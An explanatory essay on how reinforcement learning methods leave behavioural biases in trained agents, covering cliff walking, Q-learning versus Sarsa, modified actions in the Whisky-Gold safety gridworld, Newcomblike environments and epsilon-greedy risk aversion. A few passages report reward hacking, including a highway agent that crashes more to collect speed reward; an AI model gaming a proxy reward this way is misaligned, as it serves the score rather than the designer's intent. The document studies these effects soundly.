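# Behavioural biases that reinforcement learning schemes leave in trained agents, and how to reveal them

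## What a behavioural bias is and where reward leaves room for one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Different training methods can produce agents that score equally well on the same task but act differently. For example, one driving agent may follow close behind the car in front while another keeps a longer distance. A behavioural bias is a difference of this kind that comes from the training method and that the reward did not require. The score does not reveal the bias, so anyone who wants to predict how a trained agent will act has to know where the bias comes from.

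### States, actions and return

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) explains the basic vocabulary with a small gridworld. The agent starts in the lower left corner. The goal is nine squares to the right in the same row, and the squares between are a cliff. The agent's position is its state, and its actions are the moves to neighbouring squares. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +50, walking off the cliff gives −100, and either one ends the episode. Any other square gives −1.

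A policy is the rule, often probabilistic, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, and training looks for a policy that maximises the expected return. The shortest safe route goes up one square, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal. It crosses ten ordinary squares, so its return is 40. A route one row higher takes two more moves and has a return of 38.

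Most designers also discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γ to the power k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the 50 points at the end of the shortest route count for about 17. Jensen adds that evaluators generally drop the discount when they score the finished agent, so the training objective and the evaluation score can differ from the start.

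### The update rules

Value-based methods estimate how much return follows from each action in each state, written Q(s, a), and pick the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. Q-learning then makes this change:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Each update moves the old estimate a small fraction α of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest current estimate, whether or not the agent goes on to take that action. The agent often takes a different one, because always following its estimates would leave much of the grid untried. A common remedy is to act at random with a small probability ε. Q-learning therefore learns about one policy from experience gathered under another, which makes it an off-policy method.

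Sarsa changes one term:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next, including random moves, so Sarsa is on-policy. Some random moves beside the cliff take the agent over the edge, so Sarsa's estimates for the edge squares include those falls, unlike Q-learning's.

Policy-gradient methods skip the table of estimates and adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The simplest is REINFORCE:

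θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s)

The policy π has parameters θ, G is the return that followed the action, and the last term is the direction of change in θ that makes that action more probable. An action followed by a high return becomes more probable, in proportion to that return, and an action followed by a negative return becomes less probable. The rule does not compare the action with the best alternative. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) notes that value-based methods exploit the recursive relation between the value of one state and the next, while basic policy-gradient methods only follow a gradient that they estimate from samples.

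Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) refines the same idea by reusing each batch of experience for several steps while limiting how much the new policy can gain by moving away from the one that gathered the batch. According to *Part 2*, OpenAI's tutorial on kinds of algorithm, PPO belongs to a family that improves a local approximation of performance and almost always learns on-policy. GRPO, common in the training of language models, is a close relative of PPO. Evolution strategies instead run whole episodes with many randomly altered copies of the policy's parameters, then shift the parameters towards the copies that scored well, without crediting any single action.

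Here, a scheme is the combination of training objective, update rule and way of gathering experience. Q-learning with 10% random moves and Q-learning with 30% are different schemes.

### A definition

Comparing behaviour requires a number for it. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour measure as any function that takes a policy and returns a single number, which is higher when the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. Tailgating, for example, is measured as the probability that a car close to the one ahead does not slow down, and jerkiness in a robot as the squared change in its action from one observation to the next. The measure has to cover many episodes because a behaviour may be odd only in its frequency, as with a music recommender in the paper that answers a tenth of all queries with the same song.

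We call such a measure b. On the grid, b is the number of squares directly above the cliff that the agent enters on its way to the goal, and it ranges from 0 to 8.

Training is partly a matter of chance. The random seed settles the initial parameters and the exploratory moves, so a scheme run with a thousand seeds yields a thousand somewhat different policies. The bias of scheme A relative to scheme B is the difference in the mean of b between their policies at the same return, j:

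bias(A, B) = E( b | scheme A, return j ) − E( b | scheme B, return j )

Comparing agents with equal returns controls for skill. This matters because a half-trained agent differs from an expert in many ways that reveal little about the training scheme. Exactly equal returns are rare, so researchers have to accept a narrow range of returns and use many seeds.

The returns also have to be measured in the same fixed test. With random moves switched off, the edge route returns 40 and the route above it returns 38. With them switched on, some agents on the edge fall, and the order can reverse. *CAMEO* (2022) uses the cliff to illustrate how optimal policies can differ in risk, with Q-learning on the edge and Sarsa on the longer, safer path. This is slightly imprecise, because only the edge route is optimal from the usual starting square once the random moves stop. Comparing means can also miss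 differences between schemes. If half of A's agents always follow the edge and half never do, while each of B's agents follows it half the time, the means are equal even though the schemes produce quite different agents.

If the agent starts three squares higher, the goal is twelve moves away, and the 55 routes of that length tie exactly, each with a return of 39. One of them drops straight down and runs along the whole edge, with a b of 8, while another stays high until the last column and has a b of 0.

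The definition compares schemes with each other, so it misses any tendency they share. Comparing agents with the return-maximising policy could reveal such a tendency, but this measure mixes behaviour with lost return. It also needs a single best route. The usual start has one, so any agent that keeps away from the edge counts as cautious, but the higher start has no single best route.

Averaging over all equally good policies would reveal a shared tendency, but the result depends on the weights chosen. Weighting the 55 routes equally gives a mean b of about 3. A policy that tosses a coin wherever two moves are equally good gives about 6.8, because it tends to use up its downward moves early. An agent with a b of 5 is therefore reckless by the first standard and timid by the second. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies the whole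 set of optimal policies without averaging, by listing the optimal actions in each state and ignoring their relative probabilities. Comparing two schemes avoids having to choose weights, but shows only how biased one is relative to the other.

### Where reward leaves room

Reward most plainly leaves room for a bias when several actions are equally good. A task may have several optimal policies, all with the same optimal values (*Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, 2022), so even an agent with perfect value estimates would need some other basis for choosing between them. Such ties are very common in gridworlds, and *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports that they make an agent's next move hard to predict accurately.

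The "jitter" of game-playing agents is a visible example of a tie. Many agents switch rapidly between actions such as left and right, so that later moves undo earlier ones. The deep Q-network, which DeepMind trained to play Atari games from the screen, twitched its paddle in Breakout even when the ball was far away. This looks incompetent to a human viewer, because an animal that moved like that would waste energy. But the game has no penalty for movement, and "do nothing" is just another action the agent can choose. A twitching policy and a still one earn the same return as long as the paddle gets back in time. The tie would disappear on the cliff grid, where a step away and back loses two points. Designers can also remove much of the jitter by making the agent repeat each chosen action for a fixed number of steps. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt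 and colleagues, 2019) discusses this common technique.

Whether jitter counts as a bias depends on the comparison. An agent that picks evenly and independently among three tied actions will change its action two-thirds of the time on average. Against that baseline, jitter is expected, and the agent that keeps its paddle still needs explaining. When two schemes are compared, jitter is a bias of one only if the other produces less of it at the same return. Some of the jitter in a recording may also come from exploration that was left on.

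Near-ties between policies probably matter more than exact ties. *Exploration Potential* (2016) shows that a policy very different from the best one can have a value that approaches the optimum, unless the best policy is unique in a strong sense. The Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* points out that modern video games and naturalistic foraging tasks offer many strategies that earn good enough rewards, so we can no longer tell what the agent does from its reward alone.

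Reward also leaves behaviour open in states that the agent did not meet in training. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a policy with the best possible value from the start takes optimal actions on every history it can reach. This does not imply that it would act optimally on histories it cannot reach. *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs* (2021) calls a policy return-optimal but not Bellman-optimal if it does as well as possible from the start yet would choose badly in some state it never enters. One of its proofs relies on two policies that are both optimal in one environment, but only one of them is optimal in another.

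Jensen's simulations show the same gap on the cliff grid. Late in training, an agent that always took the action it rated highest had good estimates around its usual path but had not learned the values of distant squares. If it were placed on one of those squares, its move would depend on whatever estimates it had there. Rachum and colleagues warn that a policy may act arbitrarily on observations it never visits, so a value of b computed on a badly chosen set of observations can pick up noise that never appears in ordinary use. Still, a leftover tendency could do the most harm in these states, because no reward has ever corrected it there. *can we learn much by studying the behaviour of rl policies*, a LessWrong post, likewise predicts that studying agents' choices will be most interesting when conditions shift or computation is scarce.

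Stopping learning early also leaves room for a bias. Q-learning is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy, but as Jensen explains, only in the limit of infinitesimal learning rates and unlimited sampling of every state and action. Real training ends long before that, and schemes that would eventually reach the same policy may still have different ones when training stops.

Dereventsov, Starnes and Webster (2022), in *Examining Policy Entropy of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalization Tasks*, trained a policy-gradient agent and a Q-learning agent to name handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Both solved the task in about the same time, but for most of training the policy-gradient agent never answered 2, 7 or 8. They conclude that the two agents behave fundamentally differently despite equal policy values. This conclusion is better supported for the end of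 training than for the middle, because an agent that never gives three of the ten answers cannot average much above 0.7. A fair comparison during that period would use a Q-learning agent with the same return.

### Other things that go by similar names

In statistics, the bias of an estimator is its average error. Q-learning's estimates are biased because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates, which is often too high. *Balanced Q-learning* (2021) counted how often different variants chose to go left from one state of a test problem, over 500 trials, and found that overestimation can help or hurt depending on the rewards. An error in the estimates can therefore cause a behavioural bias, but it doesn't always. For example, if every estimate in a state is too high by ten points, the agent's choice stays the same.

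Intrinsic reward is an additional reward that the agent generates itself, for instance for reaching something new. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) describes agents that trained on a weighted sum of the game's reward and a learned intrinsic reward. As expected, the agents more often chose the actions that had more learned reward. Such behaviour follows from the reward used in training, so it is not a bias left over from training.

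Designers give agents some tendencies on purpose. Maree and Omlin (2022), for example, add a term to the training objective to give agents a characteristic style. Hessel and colleagues discuss a less visible case, clipping every reward to between −1 and 1. When all the rewards are larger than 1, the agent learns to collect rewards often rather than to seek large ones. The clipped objective is part of the scheme, but its unintended side effects still count as behavioural bias, so the line between intended tendencies and biases is not sharp here.

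A badly specified reward is a different fault. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the term reward hacking for cases in which optimising a proxy objective leads to highly undesirable policies. The reward in a simulated highway that Rachum and colleagues built had mildly unwelcome results. Their agent lost 1 point for a collision and gained up to 0.4 per step for speed and 0.1 for keeping right. It first learned to survive, but after about four million steps it began to drive faster and crash more, because the reward for extra speed outweighed the penalty for crashes. The remedy is to change the reward, since another scheme that maximised the same reward competently would probably produce the same behaviour.

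There are three views of what determines an agent's behaviour where the reward does not. The first is that the training objective determines it, because each scheme optimises a slightly different quantity and its agents do what is best by that quantity. The second is that the course of learning determines it, through errors in estimated values and early successes that become habits. The third is that the agent's initial parameters or starting policy, and the experience it happened to have, explain more of its behaviour than the update rule does.

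## The view that the training objective decides behaviour

Every update rule moves an agent towards the solution of some equation. If two schemes have different equations, their agents should end up behaving differently, however long they train. On this view, we can predict how an agent will act by writing down the equation behind its update rule and solving it.

### Cliff walking

The standard textbook demonstration uses a longer cliff than Jensen's. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns, with the start in the lower left corner, the goal in the lower right and ten cliff squares between them. The agent loses 1 point for every move. If it steps onto a cliff square, it loses 100 points and returns to the start, and the episode continues. Future rewards are not discounted. The agent acts at random 10% of the time, choosing evenly among up, down, left and right.

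The shortest route again follows the edge, in 13 moves. It passes through ten squares directly above the cliff, and in each of them the agent takes a random step down with probability 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The chance of getting past all ten is 0.975¹⁰, or about 0.78, so the agent falls in roughly 22% of attempts. It therefore falls about 0.29 times for every arrival at the goal and loses about 29 points per episode. A route one row higher takes only two more moves, and an agent on it falls only after two unlucky moves close together.

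Q-learning still settles on the edge, while Sarsa takes its detour and collects more reward during training.

The square just above the start shows how the two updates lead to this. From there the agent can move right, onto the first edge square, or up, towards the detour. If the agent makes no more random moves, the best action on that edge square is to continue right, which is worth −11. Going up or left is worth −13, and stepping down is worth −113, because the agent loses 100 points and then needs 13 moves from the start. Q-learning's update uses the highest of these values, −11, so moving onto the edge is worth −12, compared with −14 for moving up. The table contains the correct value of −113 for stepping down, but because it is never the highest, it doesn't affect the values of neighbouring squares.

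Sarsa's update uses the action that the agent takes next. With the same values, the average over many visits is:

0.925 × (−11) + 0.025 × (−13 − 13 − 113) = −13.65

One edge square lowers the estimate by 2.65 points, which is more than the return lost by taking the whole detour, and nine more such squares follow. Random moves on the detour lower its value far less. Sarsa takes the detour because it has the higher expected return with 10% random moves, not because Sarsa is averse to risk as such. Agents can also learn caution from small samples, but that is a separate matter.

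### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Exploration is one of several things that can make an agent's actions differ from those its policy selects. A robot may have a damaged actuator, a safety constraint may rule out certain moves, or compressing a policy to fit smaller hardware may introduce errors. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe all of these with one model. They start with a Markov decision process, the usual formal model of an environment, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They add a function P(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. For a constraint, P gives forbidden actions zero probability and rescales the probabilities of the others. They call π the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical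 policy.

In an ordinary decision process, the usual training objectives have the same solutions. Langlois and Everitt show that this is no longer true when something alters the agent's actions.

Reward maximisation looks for the policy with the highest return as measured in the environment:

π = argmax E( R₀ + γ R₁ + γ² R₂ + … | π )

Evolution strategies optimise this objective. A policy satisfies it exactly when the policy is optimal for the modified process (Proposition 1), which follows directly from the definitions.

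Bellman optimality is the objective behind Q-learning. It requires values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E( maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) )

and a policy that picks the action with the highest value. P does not appear in this equation. By Proposition 2, its solutions are therefore the optimal policies and values of the process without any modification. The agent acts as though every choice went through, even if hardly any do.

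Sarsa's equation has the value of the next action in place of the maximum:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E( Q(s′, a′) )

In a modified process this is ambiguous, because a′ could be the action the policy picks or the action the agent executes. Langlois and Everitt treat the two readings as separate objectives. The virtual policy value takes a′ from π, so Virtual Sarsa, an algorithm for this objective, draws an extra action from the policy to use only in the update. Proposition 3 shows that this objective has the same solutions as Bellman optimality, so it too ignores modifications.

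The empirical policy value takes a′ from P, and Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the agent executes next. According to Proposition 4, for any fixed policy, the resulting values are the true expected returns if the agent executes a now and modifications apply from then on. But the policy then picks the action with the highest value as though that action were certain to be executed, so an agent trained this way allows for modifications in later steps but overlooks them in the current one.

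Sometimes no policy satisfies this last objective. In Langlois and Everitt's example, the agent has three actions in one state. One is worth 2 points and another −2. The third gives 1 point and lets the agent choose again, but if the policy picks it with probability 1, the environment executes the −2 action instead. The third action has the highest value whenever the policy picks it with probability below 1, so the policy should always pick it. But once the policy always does, the action's value drops to −0.8 and the policy should switch.

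Langlois and Everitt also prove that the algorithms reach these solutions where they exist. Q-learning converges to the optimum of the unmodified process if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. Both forms of Sarsa also require the rate of random moves to fall towards zero. Executing every action infinitely often is harder to ensure than usual, because a modification can prevent the agent from ever executing some action, however much its policy explores.

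### The whisky experiment

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a small task called Whisky-Gold that tests this. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a piece of gold, which ends the episode. On the way it can step on a flask of whisky for 5 points, but then 90% of its actions become random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. They trained Rainbow, an improved version of the deep Q-network, for a million steps, once with its usual Q-learning update and once with a Sarsa update. The Q-learning version drank the whisky and earned less than the Sarsa version, which walked around it.

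Leike and colleagues attributed the result to the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. Q-learning learns the best policy assuming the agent can follow it. After the whisky, the best policy is still to go straight to the gold, so under that assumption the whisky adds 5 points with no drawback. Sarsa instead learns the value of what the agent will actually do, including its stumbling.

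Langlois and Everitt repeated the experiment with four algorithms on a smaller grid, four squares by two. Random moves do less harm in a small space, so they biased the moves away from the gold. After the agent drank the whisky, the environment replaced 90% of its actions with moves that went down or left with a probability of 40% each and up or right with 10% each. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy called UH-CMA-ES learned to avoid it. Langlois and Everitt give inconsistent figures for the amount of training (10 or 15 runs per agent, and 10 million or 100 million steps), but they report that all the final policies of a given agent made the same choice.

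The result for Virtual Sarsa counts against the earlier explanation. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, because it evaluates the policy it is following, yet it learns to drink the whisky, as Q-learning does. The outcome can be predicted from whether the modification enters the equation that the algorithm solves. This is consistent with a remark by Leike and colleagues, who limited Rainbow to one-step updates because the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky with three-step updates. Three-step updates add up the rewards from three executed actions before turning to an estimate, so the target included the whisky's effect on those actions.

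Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are both on-policy and both avoid the whisky, but they behaved differently when Langlois and Everitt tested them on a choice among three arms with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. In this test, the environment mostly executes the arms to which the policy gives a low probability. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa put all their probability on the best arm and averaged a reward of −0.46. The evolution strategy put 65% on the worst arm and 2% on the best, and averaged 0.55. Empirical Sarsa fails here because the modification affects the current action, the only step at which the algorithm doesn't allow for it.

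Langlois and Everitt also tried REINFORCE in this task. Over 100 runs, its final policies gave the best arm a mean probability of 0.51 and the middle arm 0.49, which matches none of the other algorithms. This average could come from agents that mix the two arms or from agents that each settle on one. REINFORCE's update follows the slope of expected return only if the executed action came from the policy itself. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behaviour to future work, so their four objectives do not cover policy-gradient methods.

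The choice of what to record as the action affects behaviour as much as the update rule does. Suppose a robot's wheels slip on a tenth of its moves beside a cliff. If the training log contains the robot's movements, Q-learning treats each slip as an action the robot could have declined, and it chooses the edge. If the log contains the commands, Q-learning treats the slips as part of how the world responds to a command, and it takes the detour. Langlois and Everitt similarly note that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa would learn to avoid the whisky if they observed the actions before modification. Q-learning therefore ignores modifications only when it learns from the modified actions, and anyone predicting an agent's behaviour from its training objective needs to know which actions were logged.

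The model also applies to a supervisor who interrupts the agent, and *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) extends it to drones that observe only part of their situation.

Langlois and Everitt also use causal diagrams to work out which objectives give an agent an incentive to steer towards states where modifications restrict it less. *Discovering Agents* (2022) questions how reliable such analysis is, because one diagram can support different conclusions depending on how the reader interprets it, and it lists Langlois and Everitt's paper among the applications affected. However, the four propositions follow from the equations rather than the diagrams, and the whisky results agree with them.

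An agent can also do well on Whisky-Gold without any training on it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave a text version to four language models, which scored between 43.8 and 47.9 against an estimated maximum of about 45.

### When rewards depend on the policy itself

In Langlois and Everitt's model, the world responds only to the action the agent executes. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study environments that also respond to the policy. In one of their examples, a self-driving car's careful driving prevents accidents on any given day, but once other drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they cut in front of it more often.

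The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A player can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box that contains a small prize. A predictor has filled the closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave the open one. In Bell and colleagues' version, the policy takes the closed box alone with probability p, and the predictor puts 10 points in it with the same probability. The open box always holds 5 points. For any given p, taking both boxes is worth 5 points more than taking the closed box alone. But the policy's overall expected reward is 5 + 5p, so the best policy always takes the closed box alone and earns 10.

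A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected return available, given that the agent is following that policy. Always taking one box is not ratifiable, because the closed box would be full and the player would get 15 by taking both. The only ratifiable policy here is always taking both boxes, although it earns just 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, provided that its choices become greedy and its value estimates become accurate in the limit. If some other action were better under the final policy, the estimates would eventually reflect that and the agent would change its behaviour. The result covers both Q-learning and Sarsa, despite their different updates, because both assign values to actions. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work in which learners that assign values directly to policies usually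 end up with the best policy among those they consider. They leave the case of policy-gradient methods open.

The theorem requires the agent to keep exploring forever. Otherwise, Bell and colleagues can guarantee only that the actions the policy takes are equally good. An agent that always takes one box satisfies this trivially and may never find out what taking both would pay.

Some value-based learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, another puzzle from decision theory, a player chooses between two cities and loses if Death, who can predict the player's policy, has gone to the same one. The only ratifiable policy is a fair coin toss. An agent that picks its highest-rated action except for occasional random moves always favours one city, so it cannot converge to the coin toss and keeps switching which city it favours. Bell and colleagues also ran agents that choose better-rated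 actions more often and become less random with time. In a lopsided version of the game, these agents reached the ratifiable mixture reliably only if their randomness decreased slowly enough. So even when the objective has a single solution, the learning schedule can determine whether the agent reaches it.

### Whether the differences last

One objection is that most tasks are ordinary decision processes, where all of these objectives have the same optimum, as Langlois and Everitt acknowledge. If the designer gradually reduces the random moves to zero, Q-learning and Sarsa both eventually learn the path along the edge of the cliff, so they differ only earlier in training.

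The objection is correct about the limit, and on the cliff the difference disappears before ε reaches zero. Each of the ten edge squares carries a risk of ε/4 of falling, and a fall loses about 107 points once the wasted moves are included. The detour loses 2 points. The expected loss from falling equals the detour's when ε is roughly 0.75%, and below that Sarsa takes the edge path. But many agents finish training with more exploration than this. Leike and colleagues reduced Rainbow's random moves from 100% to 1% in most of their environments. At 1%, Sarsa would still take the detour on the cliff, though the detour would be better by less than a point. The detour also remains when the designer switches off exploration after training, because the agent still acts on the estimates it learned with exploration on.

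The objection fails where the modification is permanent. The whisky makes actions random however long the agent trains, and a worn actuator stays worn as the learning rate falls. Langlois and Everitt kept exploration at 10% throughout, but they state that this made no difference to the final policies in their environments.

A more serious limitation is that the agents in these examples earn different returns. The whisky drinker earns less than the agent that avoids the flask. With random moves switched off, the cliff agent that walks along the edge earns −13, while the one that takes the detour earns at best −15. These results show that the objective can change behaviour, but not that it does so when returns are equal.

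On Jensen's grid, 55 routes tie, each returning 39 in a test without random moves. With random moves on, entering any square directly above the cliff lowers Sarsa's estimate, so accurate estimates lead the agent to one of the ten routes that avoid those squares. This preference among equal routes is a bias in the strict sense, and the objective explains it. Q-learning's equation assigns all 55 routes the same value, so the same reasoning doesn't predict which one its agent will take. Something outside the equation has to break the tie. In Langlois and Everitt's code, the agent takes the first of the tied actions in a fixed order, so on this grid the route would depend on the order in which the programmer listed the moves.

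Sarsa prefers the high routes at any constant rate of exploration, but the preference weakens as the rate falls. At 10% random moves, each edge square lowers a route's value by several points. At 0.1%, it lowers the value by a few hundredths of a point, well below the error in an agent's estimates.

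## The view that learning decides behaviour: errors in estimated values

The equations behind Q-learning and Sarsa describe agents whose value estimates are correct. In practice, an agent estimates values from limited samples, and its own choices determine which samples it gets. The second view of leftover behaviour is that an agent's tendencies come from the errors that learning fails to correct. Value-based learners can become risk-averse or risk-seeking in this way, even if the reward favours neither.

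### Why low estimates last

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its average reward is also 0.5. The agent estimates each action's value as the average of that action's past rewards. It tries each action once, then always picks the one with the higher estimate.

If B gives a reward of 0, the agent estimates B's value at 0 and picks A from then on. It gets no more data about B, so it never corrects this underestimate. If B gives a reward of 1, the agent picks B again, and further rewards correct the overestimate by pulling it down towards 0.5.

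Agents that start with a lucky payoff eventually leave B too. B's average fluctuates around 0.5, and once it drops below 0.5 the agent switches to A for good. Half of all agents leave B after the first trial. About 8% are still picking it after 100 trials of B, and 2.5% after 1,000. Averaged over many agents, the final estimate of B is about 0.21, less than half its true value.

Actions A and B have the same expected return, so these agents' preference for A is a behavioural bias in the strict sense. The training objective explains Sarsa's detour around the cliff but not this preference, because an agent that knew both expected returns would be indifferent between the actions.

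Random choices weaken the bias without removing it. Suppose the agent picks at random 10% of the time. It tries B in 95% of rounds while B has the higher estimate and in 5% of rounds while B has the lower one. Low estimates of B therefore change 19 times more slowly than high ones and last longer. In the long run, the agent rates B above A only about 19% of the time. With 1% random choices, this falls to about 7%.

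These figures assume a plain average, in which each new payoff changes the estimate by a smaller fraction of the error. Q-learning usually has a constant learning rate α, so the influence of old payoffs fades and the estimate of B never settles, which makes the bias stronger. When 10% of choices are random, the agent rates B above A only 5% of the time, whatever the value of α.

### Hot stoves and bumblebees

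Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. They argued that risk aversion and resistance to change in people and organisations, which observers usually attribute to personality or culture, can both arise from the habit of repeating what has worked. On their account, the effect weakens when adaptation is slower or less precise, which fits the figures for random choices above. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the argument to learners, such as an agent with 10% random choices, that sample an apparently inferior alternative less often without avoiding it altogether.

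Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002), in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, found risk aversion in simulated bumblebees that foraged for nectar. An evolutionary algorithm selected the learning rules of the bees' small neural networks according to how much nectar the bees collected. The resulting bees preferred flowers with a constant amount of nectar to flowers with a variable amount and the same average, even after evolving in a world without risk. This preference came from the way they learned. Explaining it doesn't require the assumption, which economists often use to explain risk aversion, that each additional unit of reward is worth less than the last.

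### A theorem about ε-greedy

Under the ε-greedy rule, an agent picks its highest-rated action except for occasional random choices. Haupt and Narayanan (2022; journal version 2024) proved in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* that this rule produces risk aversion under fairly general conditions. They study bandit problems, in which the agent chooses repeatedly from the same actions and its choices don't affect what happens next. They call an algorithm risk-neutral if, in the long run, it picks actions with equal expected payoffs equally often, and perfectly risk-averse if the probability of picking the least risky of the best actions tends to 1.

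Their theorem states that ε-greedy is perfectly risk-averse under the following conditions:

- The rate of random choices εₜ falls to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite. A rate of 1/t qualifies.
- One action has a fixed payoff, and no other action has a higher average.
- The payoffs of the other actions have symmetric, continuous distributions. The result also holds for a payoff of +1 or −1 with equal chance, which is action B after a change of scale.

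The first condition is standard because an agent that explores this way eventually finds the best action if there is only one. The bias therefore does not imply that the exploration schedule was badly chosen.

The proof follows the running total of B's payoffs, each measured relative to A's. While the total is above zero, B looks better and the agent picks it in almost every round, so the total keeps changing, but once it falls below zero, the agent rarely picks B and the total hardly changes. Haupt and Narayanan show that the time since the total last crossed zero grows without limit. A random walk stays above zero for n steps with probability about 1/√(πn), so after a long time without a crossing, the total is almost certainly below zero.

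Haupt and Narayanan also ran simulations of 100 runs each, with an exploration rate of 1/t. When one action had a fixed payoff of 0 and two risky actions had payoffs that averaged 0, the agent soon picked the safe action nearly every time. It did the same when the risky payoff had a lopsided distribution. When every action was noisy, the agent still picked the less noisy ones more often, but not exclusively, so the near-total preference depends on having a completely safe action.

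The bias can also reduce return for a long time. *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026) reports a simulation in which the risky action gave a reward between −1 and 1.2, averaging 0.1, while the safe action gave 0 and a third action gave −1. The agent provably comes to prefer the risky action eventually, but after 1,000 steps it still chose the safe one more than half the time. Much of this delay is due to the exploration rate of 1/t, which adds up to only about 7.5 random choices in the first 1,000 steps, or 2.5 for each action. An agent whose first estimate of the better action is too low therefore has very few chances to correct it.

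### Two ways to correct the bias

Haupt and Narayanan's first correction gives more weight to payoffs from actions that the agent was unlikely to pick. The agent divides each payoff by the square root of the probability with which it chose the action:

estimate of a = (1 / Nₐ) × sum of ( r / √p )

Here Nₐ is the number of times the agent has picked a, and p is its probability of picking a in the round that produced r. If the agent picks B with probability p, the variance that B adds to the total per round is p × (1/√p)² = 1 times the variance of B's payoff, whatever p is. The total then moves equally fast above and below zero, so the agent comes to prefer each action half the time.

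The proof covers only two actions, both with an average payoff of zero and one with a fixed payoff, and it requires the exploration rate to fall more slowly than 1/√t. In simulations, the correction also worked for two noisy actions with a higher average payoff. It failed with an exploration rate of 1/t, and also when Haupt and Narayanan added a third, clearly worse action.

Dividing by p rather than its square root is the standard way to get an unbiased estimate. In simulations, this made the agent prefer the risky action. In the example with 10% random choices and payoffs measured relative to 0.5, it would reverse the split, so that the agent rated B higher 81% of the time. An agent's estimates can therefore be statistically unbiased while its behaviour is still biased, because its choices depend on how long each error lasts as well as on the average error.

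The second correction adds a bonus to actions that the agent has tried less often:

estimate of a = average payoff of a + ρ √( log t / Nₐ )

The bonus for a neglected action grows until the agent tries it again, so an unlucky start doesn't rule the action out. Haupt and Narayanan prove that a sufficiently large ρ makes the agent risk-neutral among any number of equally good actions. In their simulations, a ρ of 2 was enough and 0.02 was not.

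Their 2026 paper applies the theorem to recommendation systems, which use customers' responses to learn which products to highlight. If a platform has more accurate measurements of how well its own brand suits customers than of how well rival brands do, ε-greedy will favour its own brand over rivals of equal quality. Established products could benefit in the same way. Haupt and Narayanan also discuss lending, where a lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Groups with more variable credit histories could therefore face refusals that their average repayment does not justify. The theorem and the simulations support these applications, but there is no data from a deployed system. Commercial recommenders also share information between similar products and customers, which could correct some of the errors that a simple average would keep.

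### The opposite error

Q-learning also tends to overestimate the value of actions because it uses the highest of several noisy estimates. The error grows with the number of actions. Suppose every action in a state has a true value of 0 and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of two estimates averages 0.56 and the highest of ten averages 1.54.

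Learning one estimate from another, which is known as bootstrapping, spreads the error to earlier states. Let c be the amount that taking the maximum adds, and suppose that every state has errors of the same size and that fresh noise keeps replacing the old. If the estimates are too high by m on average, the highest one is too high by m + c, and the discounted target by γ(m + c). The estimates stop rising when m = γ(m + c), which gives

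m = γc / (1 − γ)

With ten actions and γ at 0.9, m is about 14, which is nine times the error from a single maximum. With γ at 0.99, m is about 152.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993) identified this problem in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. If errors are spread evenly between −e and e, the highest of n estimates is too high by e(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. They focused on agents that estimate values with a neural network or a similar function instead of a table, because the errors of such a function can persist. They warned that the overestimates could prevent Q-learning from finding a good policy, especially when γ is close to 1.

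The agent's choices change only if the overestimates are uneven, and they usually are. Suppose one door leads to a state with ten actions and another to a state with two, and every action is worth 0. With standard normal errors, the agent values the first door at 1.54 on average and the second at 0.56, so it tends to choose the door with more actions behind it. This is another behavioural bias, because the two doors have the same return. Noisier estimates behind a door have the same effect as more actions. Noise can therefore make an agent avoid an action that it samples directly, yet favour a state with several noisy actions.

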